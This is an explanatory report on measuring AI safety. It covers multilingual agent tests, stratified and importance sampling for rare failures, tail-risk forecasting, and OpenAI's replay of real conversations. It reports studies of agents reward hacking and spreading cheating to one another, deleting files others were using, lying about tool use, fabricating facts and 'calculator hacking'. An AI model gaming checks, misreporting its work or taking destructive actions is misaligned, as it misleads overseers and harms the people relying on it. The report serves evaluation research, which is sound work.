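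With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 40 percent by about 8 points in either direction. Dividing the tasks by risk and situation leaves about 30 in each group and roughly doubles that margin. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once.

### Why the comparison with chat is only indicative

These results look much worse than those of the earlier chat test, where the two models gave acceptable responses 85.1 and 73.7 percent of the time. The best results for any single model and kind of risk were about 60 to 70 percent for agents and about 99 percent for chat. But the tests differed in more than the setting:

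| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models |
| Subjects | Jailbreaks, privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Languages | Ten | Nine, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped |
| Items per language | Up to 699 | 156 |

Agents can also fail in ways that chatbots can't. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because a simulated tool didn't work properly. Seah and colleagues counted some of these cases as failures and others as impossible to assess, but both lowered the pass rate, which was the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks. An agent that handled 70 of 100 harmless tasks safely and couldn't get the tools to work in the other 30 would score 70 percent without having harmed anyone.

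Translation also caused failures, because a tool could stop working when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. The institutes also deliberately gave the agents few safeguards, so a finished product might do better. Seah and colleagues conclude only that the results may point to greater safety problems in agent work.

Grading was also harder than in the chat test. On average, one judge model disagreed with human graders on about 23 percent of tasks, and another on about 28 percent. The disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were more lenient than the human graders in most languages. In one case, the judges treated a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. They also sometimes passed an agent that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the human graders counted as partial compliance.

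People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer depends on medical practice and local law, so native speakers without that expertise may not be able to settle it.

### How agent settings multiply the cells

An evaluator can describe a type of chat use by its language, field and kind of user. For an agent, the evaluator also has to decide which tools the agent has, what it may do without asking, the state of its environment and how long the task lasts.

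Suppose an evaluator allows for only five sets of tools, three levels of permission, four states and three lengths. Each agent task would then have 180 versions. Adding 50 languages, 20 fields and four kinds of user would bring the total to 720,000 combinations, and testing 100 tasks in each would take 72 million runs.

An agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can only read a bank account can't send money to a fraudster, even if it trusts the fraudster's email. UK AISI finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, so a test of agents with read-only access would miss a growing risk.

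The state of the surroundings includes everything the agent encounters, at the start or during the task. When Hu and colleagues made their simulated software return incomplete data without an error message, average task completion fell from 67.5 to 53.4 percent. When the software returned obvious errors instead, the average fell only to 62.6 percent. An agent that performs well with complete records may therefore do much worse in a clinic where some records are missing.

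An agent's behavior depends even more on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had previously seen a teammate's cheat accepted and 32 percent among agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent for the rest. A test that starts every agent alone with a clean record would miss most of this effect.

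Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step carries an independent one-in-1,000 risk of a harmful mistake, the risk of at least one is about 1.6 percent over 16 steps, roughly the average number of tool calls in an OCCUBENCH task, and 39 percent over 500 steps. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an agent may notice and correct an early error or build on it. Evaluators therefore need to test long tasks directly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) approximates long tasks by linking shorter ones into chains of different lengths.

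Some settings may matter little, which would let evaluators test fewer combinations. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no additional successes. Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt had no significant effect either. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. UK AISI recommends trying different settings on a few representative tasks before running the full test. The tests covered two models, measured hacking ability and had limited statistical power, so they don't establish that the same settings are unimportant for safety.

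### An independent comparison of agents

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for models from many developers. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. On its reward hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

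*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Differences among the best models are therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

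How AI models rank on safety depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models did worse than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on reward hacking, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against prompt injection. A company whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from one whose agents write software.

Gray Swan sorts its results into nine risk areas, such as security, bias and loss of control. None of these areas is specific to a language, field of work or kind of user, so a hospital can't tell from the results how a model would behave as an agent in a clinic. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the items cover. It pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

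Users' complaints suggest that other agent failures also deserve attention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4 percent of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2 percent and reward hacking in 6.0 percent. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted file than a cheat that passes every check. The published reports come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where many users are programmers, so the collection is little help in judging how agents behave in hospitals or law firms.

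## Sampling methods for rare contexts and rare failures

A context that makes up 0.01 percent of use appears only about ten times in a random sample of 100,000 conversations. If the model handles all ten safely, its failure rate in that context could still be as high as 26 percent. Evaluators can learn more by sampling rare contexts more often than they occur and correcting for this afterward.

### Stratified sampling

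In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides traffic into groups, draws a set number of items from each, and weights each group's result by its share of traffic. For group *k*, let $w_k$ be the share of traffic, $r_k$ the true failure rate, $n_k$ the number of items and $\hat r_k$ the failure rate observed in them. The estimated failure rate in use is

$$\hat U = \sum_k w_k \hat r_k$$

This is correct on average however the evaluator divides the items, as long as every group gets some and they are a random draw from that group's real requests. The division affects only the chance error. If the items are independent, the variance of the estimate is

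$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat U) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2 s_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad s_k = \sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

One more item in group *k* lowers the variance by about $w_k^2 s_k^2 / n_k^2$. If an extra item would help more in one group than in another, moving an item there improves the estimate. At the best allocation no such move helps, so $w_k s_k / n_k$ must be the same for every group. With *n* items in total, this gives

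$$n_k = n\,\frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample among groups, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to testing AI models on a limited budget. A group gets more test items if it has more traffic or if its results vary more. When failure rates are below 50 percent, results vary more in groups where the model fails more often.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1 percent of requests in 99 percent of its traffic and on 20 percent of requests in the other 1 percent. The overall failure rate is then about 0.3 percent, and two thirds of the failures happen in the rare group. The table compares four ways to use 10,000 items.

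| Method | Items from the rare group | Standard error for the rare group | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 100 | About 4 points | 0.055 points |
| Proportional allocation | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.051 points |
| Optimal (Neyman) allocation | About 1,130 | 1.2 points | 0.035 points |
| Equal allocation | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.045 points |

Proportional allocation is only slightly better than a random sample. It would need about 20,800 items to match the overall precision of the optimal allocation. An equal split is also better than proportional allocation, and it gives by far the best result for the rare group.

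This allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall failure rate. If the rare group made up 0.01 percent of traffic instead of 1 percent, it would get about 13 of the 10,000 items. That is more than the one it would get in proportion to traffic, but still far too few to judge how the model treats that group. The rule can also be a poor guide for deciding whether to release an update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that it can assign few labels to the prompts that matter most to that decision.

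### Choosing sample sizes without knowing the failure rates

Neyman's rule requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to find. A standard solution is to use a small part of the sampling budget for a pilot and allocate the rest based on its results, as *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) describes for quantum computing. But with ten pilot items per group, a group with a 20 percent failure rate would show no failures about 11 percent of the time. Its estimated variation would then be zero, and the rule would allocate no further items to it.

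*TS-Neyman* reduces this risk with an algorithm that draws a plausible value for each group's variation before each new item, based on the results so far. The algorithm then picks the group where another item would help most if those values were right. A group with few items has a wide range of plausible values, so it still has a chance of being picked.

Another option is to estimate the variation with a smaller model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small Qwen model to choose which knowledge questions to ask a larger one. This cut the average squared error to about 84 percent of what random sampling gave, compared with about 91 percent for equal or proportional allocation.

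A bad guess about where human labels are needed can increase the error. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), automatic scores determined how many responses people graded in each group. The error fell for 13 of 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In one group, the automatic scores were nearly perfect, which suggested that more human labels would add little. The rule therefore cut the group's human labels from 25 to five, although the group still contributed a lot of uncertainty. The same could happen in a safety test if a judge model overlooks harmful responses in Telugu. Its confident scores would direct human graders to other languages, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

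### Importance weights and effective sample size

Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual items. If an item has probability $p_i$ in real use and the evaluator draws it with probability $q_i$, its result counts with weight $p_i / q_i$. For example, an evaluator could draw risky-looking conversations 50 times as often as others and give each one a fiftieth of the weight. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of requests that the evaluator had no chance of drawing.

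Very uneven weights make a sample less informative, because a few items then determine most of the result. The effective sample size measures this. For weights $u_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

The test in the earlier example had 950 English items and five in each of ten other languages. To match the traffic, each English item gets a weight of about 0.5, each item in nine of the other languages a weight of 9, and each item in the tenth a weight of 19. With these weights, the 1,000 items give an estimate about as precise as one from 175 equally weighted items.

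The formula assumes that failures are unrelated to the weights, so it can understate the precision of an estimate when an evaluator has oversampled the risky group. The optimal allocation in the table has an effective sample size of about 9,000, compared with 10,000 for a random sample, but its standard error is about a third smaller than the random sample's.

### Partial pooling

When a cell has only a few items, an evaluator can combine its result with those from similar cells. This method, called partial pooling, is a compromise between estimating each cell separately and giving every cell the same average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it for language model tests, especially when some items have many more results than others.

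In a simple version, the estimate for cell *k* is

$$\tilde r_k = m + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + v_k}\,(\hat r_k - m)$$

where *m* is the average failure rate across cells, $t^2$ is the variance of the true rates between cells, and $v_k$ is the chance variance of the cell's own result. With few items, $v_k$ is large and the estimate stays close to the average. With many, the cell's own result dominates.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues tested this formula and two related methods on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to the hospital (*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, 2024). Each test sample had 5,000 patients, but one included only six Hispanic women over 80. Because they drew the samples from nearly 74,000 hospital admissions, they could compare each estimate with the true value. All three methods were much more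 accurate than estimating each group separately, and the improvement was largest for groups of 25 or fewer.

The improvement comes from accepting some bias, which becomes a problem when one cell really does differ from the others. Suppose the average failure rate is 2 percent and the true rates typically differ from it by 2 points. The table shows the formula's estimates for several possible results, with the chance variance calculated from the average rate.

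| Failures in the cell | Observed failure rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 3.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5.5% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 27.5% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 38.2% |

For a typical cell with one failure in five items, 3.7 percent is a much better estimate of the failure rate than 20 percent. But if the model's true failure rate in some language is 40 percent, an evaluator with five items would probably report about 5 percent and not investigate further.

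Pooling works better when the cells are similar. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between related subdomains but treats separate domains as independent. Herlihy and colleagues let each group's estimate draw on data from other groups with the same age, race or gender. An evaluator could similarly estimate the failure rate on Swahili health questions from other Swahili questions and from health questions in other languages. This estimate would miss a problem that arises only from the combination of language and topic, as with the Swahili prompt about car theft that stood out in the item-response study.

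An evaluator looking for outliers can use the unpooled results to decide where to test further. Suppose there are 10,000 cells with five items each, and every cell with at least two failures gets another 100 items. If the true failure rate is 2 percent everywhere, about 38 cells will reach two failures by chance, and following them up will take 3,800 more items. The search takes about 54,000 items instead of the three million needed to test every cell with 300, but it would miss about a third of cells with a 40 percent failure rate and most cells with a 10 percent failure rate.

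### Rare contexts and rare outputs

The failures described so far are common within a rare context, but a model can also, very rarely, give a harmful response to a request it usually handles well. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from a context where the model fails 10 percent of the time. This causes one failure per 100,000 conversations, and a model that fails at random across all kinds of conversation could have the same overall rate. A hundred test items from the rare context would almost certainly reveal the first problem. Finding the random failures requires many more responses, though not necessarily more kinds of request.

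Both problems get worse after release. As *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, users send a deployed model more numerous and more varied requests than its testers did.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 responses to each request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0 percent of them and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

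A judge model graded these responses, and even a very accurate judge could inflate such figures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests will have at least one false alarm after 10,000 responses each. A rare false alarm only slightly changes the estimated probability of a harmful response to each request, so that estimate is more reliable than the count of requests with at least one flag. But if the true probability is also around one in 10,000, false alarms could double the estimate.

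### Estimating the probability of a rare response

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. To create it, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to that activity as the model writes, which makes harmful responses more common. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

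They then draw *n* responses from the unsafe version and correct for having done so:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $P(x_i)$ and $Q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of response $x_i$ under the original model and the unsafe version, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

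The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failure about 95 percent of the time. But Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which are too few to verify much smaller probabilities, and they excluded requests for which those responses contained no failure. An estimate of 5 in a trillion for one model and request is therefore untested.

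They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobia was about one in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings with essentially the same meaning, it was 28 percent. Testing one wording thousands of times can therefore give a precise estimate that does not apply to users who word the request differently.

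The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before responding.

Long responses are harder because the correction multiplies together one ratio for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the original model gives each token in a 200-token response just 1.05 times the probability that the unsafe version does, that response gets a weight of about 17,000 and can dominate the estimate. A low effective sample size can be a sign that this has happened, but it can't be used to detect a kind of failure that the unsafe version has not yet produced.

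In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address these problems by monitoring the effective sample size while training the unsafe version. Their method needs no examples of the failure to start. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million used 128 responses each, and 95 percent of them were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The events were appearances of particular tokens, so the true probabilities could be calculated, but the results are limited evidence of how well the method would work for harmful advice.

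In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, without using a second one, and repeatedly shift sampling effort to unfinished responses that seem to be heading toward a failure.

For closed models, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts instead. They move toward more severe behavior in stages and multiply the probabilities of each stage, so three stages of 10 percent each give a probability of one in 1,000. This worked for excessively long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests. But the prompts come from a mathematical distribution over tokens, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment.

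### Forecasting the worst request from a small test

Even if an evaluator knows the failure probability for each of 1,000 test requests, some of the next million will probably be worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much worse. They convert each request's failure probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of requests. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, but doesn't guarantee one.

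For example, suppose that one test request in 100 has a failure probability $p$ of at least 0.01 percent and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Between these two levels, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, an evaluator who has seen no failures could predict that the worst of 10,000 requests will have a failure probability of about 0.6 percent and the worst of 100,000 about 2 percent.

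Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in only 34 percent of cases.

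The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence, rather than any harmful response. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

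The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even when they do, the forecast can be wrong if the test set happens to miss a rare kind of request. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of requests. A test set of 44 requests usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained no attacks, the line fitted to it described only ordinary requests, and the forecast was too low.

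Forecasts were also too low for real user messages. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. This probability was higher than forecast for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, but the training needs a large sample that includes the rare requests. Neither the forecast nor the training can account for messages from Swahili-speaking teenagers, for example, if nobody has collected any.

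### Measuring coverage without usage records

Researchers have also looked for gaps in tests without knowing the traffic. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, and a language model gives it a label. If $A_{b,c}$ is the total activity of concept *c* on the items in benchmark *b*, and there are *K* concepts, the coverage of that concept is

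$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{A_{b,c}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} A_{b,c'}}$$

A value of 1 means average coverage for that benchmark. Averaging over benchmarks then gives the coverage of a whole set of tests.

In ten benchmarks run through Llama 3.1 8B, a small number of concepts got most of the coverage. English Premier League football was among the best covered concepts, and keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was among the worst. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1 percent, including one for regulatory compliance. The scores changed little when the researchers repeatedly removed a random fifth of the items. Using another model's features gave similar themes but a different list of concepts.

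This method could help safety evaluators find subjects they forgot to test, but only subjects the model represents. If a model's Hausa is too limited for it to have a feature for a local insult, the method can't reveal that the insult is missing from the tests. A feature can also be active on a test item that doesn't properly test its concept. And because each feature describes a single concept, the tests could cover health, Swahili and adolescence well without any item combining them.

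Another measure needs only a table of models' scores. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculates how many independent things a set of *k* benchmarks measures. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks *i* and *j*, the effective number is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}^2}$$

The measure is called spectral because it can also be calculated from the eigenvalues, or spectrum, of the correlation matrix. Ten benchmarks count as ten if they are unrelated and as one if they are identical. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between two benchmarks on a popular leaderboard, which together count as about 1.04 benchmarks.

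Among the better half of models on three leaderboards, sets of six to 12 benchmarks had effective numbers between 2.86 and 4.80. Wang also found that seven of the 12 benchmarks in the largest set were enough for "90 percent coverage", which means 90 percent of the variation in the existing scores, not 90 percent of real use. If all 12 are in English, even the best seven won't test how models behave in Swahili. The measure can also undervalue an important safety test on which every model does equally badly, because the test doesn't distinguish between them. Wang's suite had no safety benchmarks, and he draws no conclusions about behavior in deployment.

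### Choosing the weights

Weighting tests by frequency of use shows how many failures to expect, but it gives the least weight to the people and subjects that tests are most likely to miss.

To account for failures that are rare but do more damage, an evaluator can weight results by severity, multiplying each group's share of traffic $w_k$ by a harm score $h_k$. Using $w_k h_k$ in place of $w_k$ in Neyman's rule also assigns more test items to groups where failures are worse. The result depends heavily on the harm scores. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of self-harm requests, which make up 0.05 percent of traffic, and on 1 percent of everything else. Self-harm then accounts for 0.25 percent of failures. If each of those failures counts 100 times as much as any other, self-harm accounts for 20 percent of the total harm, and if each counts 1,000 times as much, it accounts for 71 percent.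 Few people could say with confidence which multiplier is right, so an evaluator should publish the harm scores and show how the result changes with them.

The choice of estimation method also depends on whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating rare failures under different penalties. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, the method that did best under roughly equal penalties often lost to one that tends to overestimate. Before a release that could lead to deaths, an estimate that is somewhat too high is usually safer than one that is too low. But overestimates could waste a lot of effort when the goal is to decide which of many small problems to fix first.

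Setting a minimum number of items for every group ensures that small groups are adequately tested without requiring anyone to quantify harm. An evaluator can meet the minimums first, then distribute the remaining items by use or severity. If a model passes all 300 items in a group, that is enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 percent for that group.

Setting a minimum number of items is practical for broad groups but not for every combination of them. Fifty languages, twenty fields, two settings and four kinds of user make 8,000 combinations, and 300 items for each would take 2.4 million items. A balanced set of 15,000 items could include 300 for every language and at least 750 for every field, setting and kind of user, because each item counts toward a minimum in all four categories. Each combination would then have about two items, so an evaluator who is especially worried about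 health questions from Swahili-speaking teenagers would still have to set a separate minimum for them.

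## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A developer with a popular chatbot already has real requests from every context in which people use it. The developer can take conversations that people had with the current model, have the next model respond instead, and count the bad responses, rather than writing test items. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation, and they checked its forecasts against what happened after release.

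### How the simulation works

Suppose a developer is about to replace model Y with model X. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
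4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge model's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, use the same judge and instructions on real conversations with X, and compare the results with the forecasts.

For example, someone might have sent GPT-5.2 four messages about a breakup. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives all four messages and GPT-5.2's first three replies, then writes its own fourth reply, which the person never sees. The simulation stops there because nobody knows how the person would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

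Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all held between August 2025 and March 2026. This gave them three releases to forecast. Of the 20 behaviors they tracked, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done. A version of GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation.

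The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI would have had only the March forecasts when deciding whether to release the model.

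### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). Results on OpenAI's hard prompts did so in seven (the 54 percent mentioned earlier).

That gap rests on only five cases, all of which replay got right and the hard prompts got wrong. Three of them concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the hard prompts on that subject, so the prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Extremist content was also very rare in real use. GPT-5.1's rate was 2.0 per 100,000 responses, or about four responses in the sample. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. Replay is probably the better guide, but with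 only three releases, its lead could easily be due to chance.

Replay also forecasts the rate itself, which a set of hard prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the forecast would then be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were much larger. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

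| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But it also predicted that the rate of emotional reliance, which matters most for lonely or vulnerable users, would fall slightly, and that rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

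Across all 60 combinations of behavior and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviors are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 range from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. For that release alone, the forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, but GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them almost as strongly, at 0.87.

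A forecast of no change was therefore hard to beat. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. Three behaviors largely determined the result. Replay's success with lying about tools roughly canceled out its failure with fabricated facts, and its worse score on calculator hacking put replay behind overall.

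Replay came closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. If replay predicts a large increase, the developer still has to work out whether it is real or an error in the simulation.

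Replay estimated rates more accurately than the hard prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The hard prompts were not a very strong baseline, because the researchers derived rates from them by fitting a line to the results of just three earlier models. They also found and corrected an error in that calculation after seeing the outcomes, and say the result should not count as confirmation. With the original March forecasts, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

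### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, apart from new kinds of disallowed content, which the audit didn't look for.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their audit found the model's use of a browser as a calculator. This is the best argument that replay can improve coverage, because test writers would have had to imagine this behavior, while replay only needed ordinary conversations that would trigger it. But it is a single example of a fairly common behavior, and the researchers found it in hindsight.

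The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehavior in real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of responses. At that rate, a behavior would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every behavior that appears ten or more times. One success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption.

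The later forecast for this behavior was the least accurate of all. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would show it 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied an 85 percent drop from GPT-5.2, but the rate had tripled. The researchers already knew what to look for, but the behavior depends on how the browser tool works, and their simulation did not reproduce the real product well enough.

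In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI had considerably changed the simulation by then, but the earlier mistake is still a reason to wait for data from real use before concluding that the behavior is gone.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected them, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's real conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulation.

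Let *r*(X→Y) be the rate of a behavior when model X responds to conversations from model Y, and *r*(X) the rate in real use of X. The forecast error for GPT-5.4 is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can partly or fully cancel out. If older conversations make a behavior look twice as common and the environment makes it look half as common, the forecast will be correct by accident.

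The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

Older conversations caused less trouble than one might expect, at least when the models came out a few months apart and people used them through the same product. But the researchers found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during that time could explain some of this variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

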